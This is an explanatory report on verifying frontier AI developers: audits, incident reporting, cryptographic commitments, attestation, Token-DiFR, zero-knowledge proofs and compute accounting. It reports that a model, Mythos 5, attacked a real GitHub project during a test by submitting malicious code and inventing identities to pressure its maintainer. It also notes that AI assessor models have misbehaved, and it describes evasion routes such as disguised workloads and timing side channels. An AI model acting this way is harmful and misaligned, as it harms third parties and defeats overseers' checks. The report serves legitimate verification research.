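Rediscovering four known incidents is weak evidence of how many the search missed. If it finds each incident with probability d, it finds all four with probability d⁴, and setting d⁴ = 0.05 gives d ≈ 0.47. At 95% confidence, the search might therefore still miss about half of all incidents. The miss rate could be even higher, since the known incidents may be easier to find than the rest. The method also relies on one of Anthropic's models to judge the conduct of others, and the company's filing with the securities regulator states that AI systems assigned to assess other models have themselves misbehaved. An auditor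 could test the search by hiding a few hundred realistic fake incidents among the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

An incident is easier to check when the developer does not hold the only records. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project on GitHub during an AISI test. It submitted malicious code and invented identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis in October. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The Australian government had no such records of its own to compare with OpenAI's account.

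Employees can report problems that do not appear in any log. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including the one on GPT-6 Astra, resigned in 2026 and publicly criticised the company's care and culture, according to *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. One person's judgement of a company's culture can help an auditor decide whom to interview and which decisions to examine, but it does not prove that the company broke a particular rule.

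### Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR's access to Anthropic is growing. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators continuous, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during training. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR's team began to receive such access in October and will publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

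*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison with banks. METR admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. METR's critical reviews in October and November are some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. But they do not answer the objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that Anthropic can also rewrite the policy under which it issues risk reports whenever it likes.

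Other industries and reformers offer several ways to make an auditor less dependent on the company.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who oversees the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private contract | The company | Usually the company | Nobody, apart from its reputation |
| Licensed verification organisation | The company, from a list of licence holders | The company | The government that grants the licences |
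| Industry body modelled on FINRA | The body sends its own examiners | All member companies, through fees | A government regulator |
| "Auditor of auditors" | Usually the company | Usually the company | A separate body that inspects audits and can revoke accreditation |

Fathom, an American non-profit, promotes licensed verification organisations. Governments would set the goals and license private bodies to check whether developers meet them, and developers that passed could receive some protection in court. Competition between these bodies might produce better tests, but developers could also choose whichever body is easiest to satisfy. Governments would have to notice this and withdraw the lax body's licence, so they would still need their own experts.

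FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that American stockbrokers must join and fund. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Under a similar body for AI, companies could not choose their own auditors, because the body's staff would examine every member. But there are only a few frontier developers, so each would supply a large share of the body's budget and technical knowledge.

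Brundage and colleagues favour an "auditor of auditors" like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. It would be a non-profit whose standards the government approves. Such a body could have read the passages that Anthropic redacted and judged whether METR's conclusions followed from them. Oversight would not stop an auditor from worrying about its next contract, so Brundage and colleagues also want new ways of paying for audits. At AAL-3, they require the money to come from someone other than the company. A government could, for example, charge every frontier developer a fee and have the oversight body assign the auditors.

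OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, which show the terms of pre-release tests. Anthropic's embedded evaluators would also see training and internal use, where there is no release to prompt a test. Neither arrangement lets outsiders stop anything. Amodei has argued since June 2026 that the government should have the power to block releases. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would make that power very hard to use and would override much state law. Amodei replied that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

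### Duties in law and the White House accord

Existing laws require developers to publish and report much more than they require them to admit auditors. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to an audit duty. Developers that sign it agree to have independent outside evaluators test models that pose "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale dangers. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's own duties still apply to companies that do not sign. The code focuses on testing models, so an evaluator could meet its requirements without examining how the company makes decisions.

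California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far they used outside evaluators, though a company may report that it used none. The law also forbids materially false statements about following the framework, so the state can test those statements in court. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified, because the definition mostly requires death, injury or a heightened risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and taking effect in January 2027, sets a general deadline of 72 hours and creates a state office to oversee developers. Neither law requires the kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, and the bills before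 Congress have not passed.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026 adds a voluntary promise by the companies to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's summary. Critics object that nobody could show such a promise to be false, and they are nearly right, because only a company with no outside partner would clearly break it. A company could keep the promise by hiring one evaluator for a three-week test of its safest product, while retaining the right to veto the results. Amodei's pledge of continuous, employee-like access is easier to test, because an evaluator can report that the company refused it a document or an interview.

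A verifiable version of the accord would name the level of audit, the deadline and the conditions. For example, each company could promise that by June 30, 2027, an auditor with no financial stake in it will complete an AAL-2 audit of all the company's release decisions since January and publish the conclusions without a company veto. On July 1, anyone could check whether the conclusions had been published, and the auditor could state whether it had received the access it needed.

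## Checking that the model in use is the model that was tested

Audit findings and test results may no longer hold after a developer retrains the model, loosens a filter or rewrites the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation).

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several ways a provider could save money without changing the product's name. The provider could send requests to a smaller model, store the weights with fewer bits per number (quantisation), limit how much the model reasons, or reuse an old answer to a similar question. If it does any of these only occasionally, customers can't tell from the text.

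Mistakes can also change a model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a bug that stopped Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely words. The bug went unnoticed for weeks, even though it put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English prompts.

### Committing to the tested version

A cryptographic commitment is a short code that fixes data in advance without revealing it. An institute makes one with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string.

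For a model, the software cuts the weights into blocks, hashes each block, and hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, called the root. This structure, a Merkle tree, lets the developer later reveal one block and prove that it belongs to the committed model. With about a million blocks, the proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

The institute or developer publishes only the root. Weights hold far too much information for anyone to guess, but an outsider might guess a short system prompt by hashing likely wordings until one matches. Adding a secret random string to the prompt before hashing it prevents this.

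A commitment to the weights alone would not reveal changes to the rest of the system, so Song's design also commits the provider to its number formats, hidden prompts and rule for choosing words. For some systems, the provider needs to commit to several models. Claude Fable 5, for example, passes dangerous requests to a weaker model, so a verifier who knew only Fable's weights would mistake a working safeguard for a substitution.

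If the system on a server later produces a different root, something has changed since the test. The change may be minor or serious, since correcting a typo in the system prompt and deleting a safety instruction both produce a new root. The government and the developer therefore need to agree in advance which changes require a new test.

A matching root shows that the server holds the right files, but the server could still be running something else. The root must also come from someone other than the provider, as Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. The best source is the institute that ran the test, if it computes the root itself from the files it tested.

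### Attestation and confidential computing

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which code or data it is running. It depends on a series of steps that begins in the chip factory, and a verifier has to trust something at each step.

| Link | What happens | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Chip key | The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip and certifies the matching public key | The manufacturer has not leaked keys or certified fake chips |
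| Start-up | The machine hashes each layer of software, from the firmware to the application, before running it | No flaw lets an intruder alter a layer after the machine has hashed it |
| Loading | The application hashes the model's files as it loads them | The application's code, which the verifier can read, does this correctly |
| Report | The chip signs the hashes together with a random number that the verifier has just sent | Nobody has extracted the key by tampering with the chip or measuring its timing or power use |
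| Check | The verifier, or a service acting for it, checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones | The service is honest and the expected hashes are right |

The random number stops a provider from replaying an old report.

Confidential computing combines attestation with an enclave that keeps the machine's owner from reading the data inside. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that it slows AI chips by less than 5%. Developers have their own reasons to want it. In a white paper written with Irregular, Anthropic presents it as a way to protect model weights from theft and to prove that users' data stay private.

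A provider could show a verifier a hundred servers running the tested model and send some customers' requests to other servers. Customers can prevent this by encrypting each request so that only a server with a valid attestation report can read it. Song's more basic objection is that attestation moves trust to the chip maker's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to leaks. Attestation also works only on certain chips, which according to Song don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

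### Running agreed code on two parties' secrets

In 2024 OpenMined, the non-profit behind PySyft, worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute to test whether two organisations could agree on code and run it in an enclave without showing each other their material.

Each organisation kept its material on its own server, along with a mock version that had the same format but invented contents. The enclave was on a third machine in Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 chip. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mock versions, and both organisations then read and signed it. They could check the enclave through attestation services run by NVIDIA and Microsoft. Each server encrypted its real material and sent it to the enclave. The enclave ran the code, returned the results to the researcher who had started the test, and shut down.

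Under this arrangement, both sides could see the code, a log of every action and the model's architecture, but Anthropic could keep the weights private and the institute its questions.

However, neither side put in anything secret. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes the demonstration as running code on private data and thinks the approach could work at scale today. But OpenMined's later account, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, states that the 2024 pilot did not reach its central goal of protecting the two organisations' actual secrets.

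The pilot is better evidence about procedure. Writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Moving the material, running the code and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that. Participants wanted a simpler sign that the result was sound, like the lock icon in a web browser.

A pilot in August 2026 did use secret prompts and the secret weights of a commercial model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the test, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. Google could not see the prompts or the answers, and the evaluators could not see the weights. But the test ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators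 relied on the enclave to keep Google out of its own machines. In the United States, NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that use private data.

Such a test covers only the copy of the model inside the enclave. If the enclave also signs the root of the weights it tested, a verifier can later check whether the weights in the public service have the same root.

### Recomputing a sample of replies

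A verifier that does not want to rely on the provider's chips can repeat some of the work on machines it trusts. It runs recorded requests and replies through the committed model and compares the results.

A model can give different replies to the same prompt, which makes it harder to check that the model in use is the one that was tested. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, researchers gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different replies, even though they had it always choose the highest-scoring word.

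The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 + 4 first, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding the other 4 changes nothing. If it adds 4 + 4 first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server is handling. The small differences sometimes change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the replies diverge from there.

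Karvonen and colleagues designed a method called Token-DiFR (for "divergence from reference") to separate this noise from real changes. For each position in a reply, a model scores every possible token. The server usually adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total, so that replies vary. A generator produces these random numbers from a starting number called the seed, so a verifier that knows the seed can reproduce them exactly.

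The verifier then feeds the provider's reply into the model, so that one early difference does not affect everything after it. At each position it calculates a gap:

δ = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓₚ + T·gₚ)

Here ℓ is a token's score, g is its noise, and T is the temperature, which sets how much the noise counts. The subscript v marks the token the verifier would have picked, and p marks the one the provider picked. If the two tokens are the same, the gap is zero. If the verifier's totals are 7.31 for its own pick, "river", and 7.29 for the provider's pick, "lake", the gap is 0.02. Rounding could easily explain a gap that small, but a gap of 2 would be suspicious. The verifier caps extreme gaps, averages them over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from runs known to be honest.

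Over 98% of tokens match exactly in honest runs. More than 95% often match even when the model has been slightly altered, so the method needs a fair amount of text to tell the two apart. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion weights. They measured how well it separated honest batches of text from altered ones with false alarms limited to 1%, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

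- **Weights cut from 16 bits to 4:** the score passed 0.999 within 300 tokens.
- **Lower precision in the model's working memory:** reliable detection typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.
- **Temperature raised from 1.0 to 1.1:** for the largest model, the basic method failed when the honest runs came from a mix of chip types. It worked within a few thousand tokens when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

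These experiments changed one model's precision and settings but did not replace it with another model. A different model should differ on many more tokens and be easier to detect. A lightly retrained version could be harder to detect, because it might differ only on a few topics that the sample doesn't cover.

When the verifier knows the seed, a provider running a compressed copy of the model also can't escape detection by adjusting the temperature, because its replies have to match particular words. Without the seed, the verifier can still check how likely each reply is under the committed model, but the provider can adjust the temperature until the average likelihood looks right, and detection then falls to near chance.

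A second version, Activation-DiFR, has the provider save a compressed record of the model's internal activity. Two tokens are then enough to detect 4-bit weights, and the records are 25–75% smaller than those of earlier methods such as *TOPLOC*. However, the record shows only that the committed model processed the text, so a provider could generate a reply with another model and then run the committed one over it. Because this saves no money, the method still deters providers from switching models to cut costs, but it does not deter a provider that wants to tamper with replies.

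Recomputing a reply requires the weights, the full prompt and the seed, which customers of a closed model don't have. A government institute could run the check in an enclave or on its own secured machines. Models often process existing text three to five times faster than they generate new text, so rechecking 1% of replies would add roughly 0.3% to the computation.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the proof shows that the model with a given root produced a given reply to a given prompt. The checker doesn't need the weights or a trusted chip.

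The obstacle has been the amount of computation these proofs require. In tests reported in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an earlier system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. In February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues still considered such proofs infeasible for large models (*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*).

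That changed in November, when Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it built with EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic had publicly promised to develop a prototype of this kind, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion weights, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives these figures:

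- One H100 chip proves about 110 tokens per second.
- The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 to 21 seconds.
- Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to do it again.

An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, as Infobae reports in *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At FlashProve's speed, proving that many tokens would take about nine seconds. Proving a text still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as processing it.

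A government could reduce this burden by requiring proofs for only a random sample of replies. Proving one reply in a thousand would add less than 10% to the chip time. The provider must send its replies before it learns which ones it will have to prove, or it could use the tested model only for those.

The harder problem is that FlashProve checks a different version of the model from the one commercial services normally run. This version uses whole-number arithmetic to avoid the rounding problem, and FlashProve checks whether each token was the highest-scoring one. Ticong reports that the researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary software with this version, and none matched its top choice at every position. An honest provider running an ordinary service would therefore fail the strict check. A looser setting accepts some deviations, but it doesn't establish how the text was written.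 The strict proof would be useful only if the institute tested the whole-number version and the provider served it.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) shows how much accuracy a model could lose by switching to whole-number arithmetic. The whole-number version of one model ranked the same next token highest as the original did at only 86.3% of positions, although two other models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Sable proves whole replies, including the random choices, for models with about 32 billion weights. A request of 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds on one chip and costs 6.4 cents. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

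Song tries to avoid the switch by leaving the ordinary service unchanged and proving random samples of its calculations, allowing for limited rounding differences. But at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work on every reply and still pass. Proving a reply from a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds.

### From commitment to verdict

Suppose that a national institute tests a model in February, and in March the developer claims, "This service runs the model the institute tested." A sample can't show that every reply came from that model, so the two sides narrow the claim to "In March, at least 95% of the service's replies came from the tested configuration." The institute could check it in five steps:

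1. **Commit.** In February the institute hashes the weights, filters, system prompt and settings that it tested, and publishes the root.
2. **Attest.** In March each server sends a signed report containing the root. The institute checks the signatures and reads the code that loads the model and applies the filters.
3. **Sample.** The institute sends 300 requests through ordinary customer accounts, spread over the month, so that the developer can't give them special treatment. The developer has committed to the seeds in advance, so it can't search afterwards for seeds that make a wrong reply look right.
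4. **Recompute.** The institute runs the 300 replies through the committed model and flags any whose average gap is above a threshold. It has set the threshold so that 1% of honest replies exceed it.
5. **Judge.** If every reply is honest, about three will be flagged by chance. Eight or more flags would happen only about 1% of the time, so the institute treats eight as an alarm.

If 5% of replies came from a compressed copy, and the method caught nearly all of them, the institute would expect about 18 flags and would have a more than 99% chance of reaching eight. If only 1% came from the copy, that chance would be a quarter. To check a stricter claim, the institute would need more requests, or longer replies to reduce false alarms.

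Suppose the institute flags 20 replies. Subtracting the three it expects by chance leaves 17, or about 6% of the replies. It should look for an innocent explanation before calling the claim false. Karvonen and colleagues found that one honest way of running the largest model produced gaps as big as those from lower precision in the working memory. If the flagged replies all come from one data centre with older chips, the institute should measure honest runs on those chips and repeat the test. If the gaps remain, the claim is false.

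With four flags, the institute would accept the claim and apply its February findings to the March service, including any mistakes in them. If the institute missed a dangerous capability in February, the March service has it too, and comparing the roots would not reveal it.

### When the prover is a state

This procedure is best suited to a company under the institute's own jurisdiction. Harack thinks confidential computing is good enough for commercial models, but its designers did not build it to withstand an attack by a great power. If a state such as the US or China tried hard to break it, relying on the hardware "might be foolhardy". A state that could extract a chip's signing key could run any model and still send the other side a valid report with the right root.

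One response is to rely less on the chips. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that needs no chips trusted by both sides. Guards and inspectors control the building, and confidential data never leave it. Powerful computers repeat the work, while small, simple devices handle the security-critical steps. Harack would combine commitments with a data centre that both sides oversee. Similar methods could check claims about training.

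Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust the prover's chips, but they may leak information about the model's weights. According to Infobae, Anthropic warns that the time FlashProve takes to produce a proof could reveal this information, a risk that the prototype does not address.

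## Checking how declared computing power was used

A company can show which model it serves and still have trained another one on the same chips. To rule that out, a verifier needs evidence for claims such as "this training run used fewer than 5×10²⁵ operations" or "these chips only ran inference". An inspector walking through the data centre would learn little, because chips look the same whatever they compute. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) set out a design that much of the later work on this problem builds on.

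### Shavit's proposal

Shavit proposes changing a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it. At random moments, the firmware would briefly freeze the chip, copy the part of a model's weights held in the chip's memory, and store a hash of the copy. The developer would keep the copy. Because the moments are random, the developer couldn't swap in false weights just before a snapshot.

Inspectors would later visit a random sample of chips, check the serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to produce a training transcript. This contains the settings, the random seed, the training data in order, and checkpoints (copies of the full weights saved at intervals). A snapshot contains millions or billions of values, so nobody could match one by luck. Shavit thinks it would also be very hard to construct a false transcript that leads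 to the same values, but nobody has proved this.

If a share q of all chips hold incriminating snapshots and inspectors check s chips at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ˢ

Suppose an owner has 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips and the rules limit a training run to 1.27×10²⁶ operations. A snapshot is incriminating only if it was saved after the run passed the limit, so Shavit calculates the chance of catching a run that reaches twice the limit. The second half of such a run would occupy about 4,000 chips, or 4% of the stock, for a year. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips will hold one from the past month, so q is about 3.8%. At that rate, 60 inspections a year are enough for a 90% chance of catching the run.

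Inspectors would have to check many more chips to catch smaller runs, or if the world had more chips. With a limit of about 10²⁵ operations and ten million chips in the world, they would have to check about 77,000 a year. If chips were three times as fast, a violator would need fewer of them, and inspectors would have to check 232,000. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, so this would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

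The design can't cover every chip. By 2023 manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which lacked the necessary security features. Owners also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, which the firmware cannot easily distinguish from training. Some chips would therefore need an exemption, and the guarantee would apply only to the rest.

### Four tasks and six layers

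Baker and colleagues, whose division of verification into four tasks appears above, describe six layers of evidence that states could combine.

One layer uses security features built into the chips, as Shavit's design does. Two more use separate devices. Network taps intercept data travelling between chips or servers, and analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each layer, if complete, would supply some evidence for all four tasks.

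A scheme's strength depends on the task it performs worst, because a cheater will choose the route least likely to be detected. Suppose a scheme detects 95% of false training records, 95% of faked test results and 90% of hidden data centres, but only 30% of secret jobs on known chips. A developer planning a forbidden run would hide it on known chips and have a 70% chance of escaping detection. Raising the detection rate for false records to 99% would not reduce that chance.

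Within a single task, extra layers help. If taps and sensors each detect half of all secret jobs, and their failures are independent, together they detect 75%. Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent, but the devices depend on some of the same precautions. For example, a guard who lets someone rewire a tap may also let them replace a power meter.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting is the main way to look for secret jobs in a known data centre. The verifier works out how much computing the chips could have done and subtracts everything the owner has declared and supported with evidence. If the remainder is too small for a violation, the claim holds.

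Take a cluster of 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of that speed. This share is called utilisation. Over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, the cluster's capacity is

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.776×10⁶ ≈ 3.1×10²⁵ operations

The owner declares one training run, of a model with 5×10¹¹ weights on 10¹³ tokens of text. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token: two to compute the output and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The declared run therefore used

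6 × 5×10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 3.0×10²⁵ operations

The difference is about 1.1×10²⁴, or 3.5% of capacity. That sounds small, but it is almost twice what Chinchilla took to train.

The bigger problem is that the verifier has to estimate the utilisation. The table shows what the operator of the same cluster could have hidden at other values. PaLM is another Google model from 2022.

| True utilisation | Capacity in 90 days | Left after the declared run | What the remainder could train |
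|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2.7×10²⁵ | Less than nothing | The chips could not have finished the declared run |
| 40% | 3.1×10²⁵ | 1.1×10²⁴ | Chinchilla, almost twice |
| 45% | 3.5×10²⁵ | 5.0×10²⁴ | PaLM, almost twice |
| 50% | 3.9×10²⁵ | 8.9×10²⁴ | PaLM, more than three times |

Each percentage point of utilisation equals 7.8×10²³ operations, more than it took to train Chinchilla. If the true utilisation was just over 51%, the remainder reaches 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

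A cheater therefore wants to appear inefficient. It could tell the verifier that its software reaches only 40% utilisation when it reaches 50%, and use the difference for a secret run. The verifier needs to know the best utilisation that a skilled team could achieve for that job on that cluster, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. Developers may also repeat some calculations to save memory, which uses capacity without adding to the six operations in the formula. Chips such as the H100 work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the verifier also needs to know which number format the job used.

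Checking that a single run stayed below a limit is easier than accounting for everything the cluster computed. To reach 5×10²⁵ operations in 90 days, this cluster would have needed 64% utilisation. If experts agree that nobody could train such a model at more than 55%, the run stayed below the limit, whatever else the chips did. This holds only if the whole run took place on these chips during those 90 days, so the verifier still has to confirm that the developer started with fresh weights rather than a partly trained model, and did not continue the training elsewhere.

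### Rerunning part of a training run

So far the declared run is only an assertion. The developer could have exaggerated it to cover up other work, or trained on forbidden data. Repeating the whole run would show whether the declaration is true, but would take as much computing power as the original. Cryptographic proofs aren't a practical alternative yet, since even for inference, producing them takes far more chip time than the work they prove. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* notes that proof-based methods for training had worked only on simple tasks such as linear regression, and considers having an outside auditor repeat the work instead.

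An auditor can save effort by repeating only a sample. Shavit adapts a method called proof of learning, which other researchers proposed in 2021 to establish who had trained a model. It works as follows:

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and commits to them with hashes, along with the data and settings.
2. After the run, the verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
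3. For each pair, a computer loads the earlier checkpoint, trains it on the declared data for that segment, and compares the result with the later checkpoint.
4. If the two sets of weights are close enough, the segment passes.

Because the developer won't want to hand over its weights and data, Shavit proposes doing the reruns on a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, and releasing only the verdict.

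The formula for chip inspections applies here too, with q as the share of false segments and s as the number of segments rerun. Suppose the developer declared that its data contained no code for cyberattacks but used such code in 1% of the segments. With 300 reruns, the chance of hitting at least one of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The 95% chance of detection from 300 reruns depends on several assumptions. The developer must commit to its records before it learns which segments the verifier will choose. False segments must make up at least 1% of the total. If they make up only 0.1%, 300 reruns have a 26% chance of hitting one, and the verifier needs about 3,000 reruns to reach 95%. Finally, a rerun must expose a false segment whenever it hits one. If it does so only half the time, 300 reruns have a 78% chance of detection when 1% of segments are false.

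The last assumption is the doubtful one, because rounding differences can make the results diverge even when a developer honestly repeats the same training. The verifier therefore has to allow some difference between the results. Honest developers will fail if the limit is too tight, but if it is too loose, a developer can add a few forbidden examples to a large batch and their effect will be indistinguishable from rounding differences.

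A developer can also forge records. It might report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the previous one ended, so that each stays under a threshold. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights that a public formula generates from a short seed, so the verifier can recompute them. The developer could also commit to its data and settings at the start, before it knows when a chip will take a snapshot. But in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts, the training data don't exist until the run is under way.

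Researchers have published attacks that beat early versions of proof of learning. Shavit's problem is harder because a state might use more computing power to forge a record than it used for the original run. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting such forgeries as an open problem. Verifiers can keep some of their tests secret, which gives them an advantage because a developer has to submit its records without knowing how someone will examine them, now or in the future.

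Rerunning 300 segments can also take a lot of computation. If the declared run has 10,000 segments, 300 are 3% of the computation, or 9×10²³ operations. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips, running at 40% utilisation, would need 26 days. Dividing the run into 100,000 segments would cut this to under three days, but the developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. Each checkpoint of this model takes up at least a terabyte (10¹² bytes), because each of the 5×10¹¹ weights needs two bytes. Storing 100,000 checkpoints would therefore take at least 100,000 terabytes. Shavit expects developers to accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one.

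### Network taps

Rerunning can confirm the declared work, but it doesn't reveal what else the chips were doing. To check that, a verifier could copy the data passing through the cables.

MIRI, a research institute in California, describes a tap on the link between a group of AI servers and the outside world. An optical splitter sends the tap a copy of the light that carries the data. The tap hashes the data in batches without interpreting them and passes only the hashes to the verifier. The servers' owner keeps the original data and a manifest that lists which job each batch belonged to.

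Later the verifier picks some hashes at random. The owner supplies the matching data inside a sealed environment at the data centre, where computers repeat the declared job to see whether it gives the same result. If a batch is missing or doesn't match its hash, the owner fails the check. If the job gives a different result, the declaration may be false or there may have been a technical fault, and the two sides need to investigate.

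The tap doesn't monitor activity inside the chips, so the approach depends on explaining all their output. A secret training run is of little use if the trained model can't leave the data centre. Smuggling out a terabyte of weights through a hidden channel of 1,000 bytes a second, such as the timing of messages, would take about 32 years. But a hidden model could answer questions inside the data centre, and a short answer, such as the design of a better training method, could be sent through that channel in seconds.

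Verifiers can make it harder to run hidden work by filling a machine's memory with random data and asking for the data back, which leaves no room for another program. Amodo, a British engineering company, has tried this way of provably wiping memory. Its first test reportedly took about 24 hours for one rack and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped.

Much of a server's traffic is unrelated to a model's input and output. Engineers log in, files load, and software coordinates the machines. MIRI asks other experts how feasible it would be to make all outgoing traffic reproducible from the incoming traffic. The links between chips carry far more data, and delays there would slow the work, so tapping them is more expensive. Baker and colleagues still want taps there because that traffic reveals more about the computation. They list using it to prove that a cluster did only what its owner claimed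 as an unsolved problem.

False alarms matter as much as missed cheating. A stray bit flip or a bug in the checking software can produce a mismatch. MIRI warns that an agreement would collapse if the verifier treated every error as a violation, but if the verifier excused every error, a cheater could blame real violations on faulty equipment. The two sides would have to test the system beforehand to learn how often it fails by accident.

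### Power sensors and slow connections

A power meter records how much electricity a rack uses over time. A verifier can use this record to tell whether the chips were busy or idle, and to estimate how many operations they performed. If an owner falsely declares that 2,000 chips were switched off for a month, the verifier can easily disprove it with the meter readings.

It is much harder to tell from a power meter what the chips were doing. Ordinary training and inference may have recognisable patterns of power use, but a cheater can disguise one as the other by adding pointless calculations. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore doubt that inspectors could use power readings to classify a determined state's workloads. They think it might be feasible if the owner gave inspectors temporary access to its code, so that inspectors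 could record the power use of each declared job on that cluster.

The claim "these chips only ran inference" is also hard to support by accounting. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, a third as many as training on one. Chips that generate text often have to wait for data from memory, so their utilisation may be much lower than in training. If the owner declares 10% utilisation, most of the cluster's arithmetic capacity is unexplained, and the verifier has to show that moving data kept the chips from doing other work.

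Scher and Thiergart prefer to make large training runs physically impractical. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group that serves 100,000 tokens a second to customers, at about four bytes per token, needs an outside connection of 0.4 megabytes a second. To train one model together, the groups would have to exchange updates to its weights. For the model in the example above, one full update is about a terabyte, which would take 29 days to send over that connection, and a large training run needs many thousands of updates.

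This would probably need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would not have to see any code, but they would have to make sure that nobody added a cable. A single group of chips can still train a small model. At 40% utilisation, 128 chips can perform 4×10²³ operations in 90 days, more than it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020.

### The pilots of 2026

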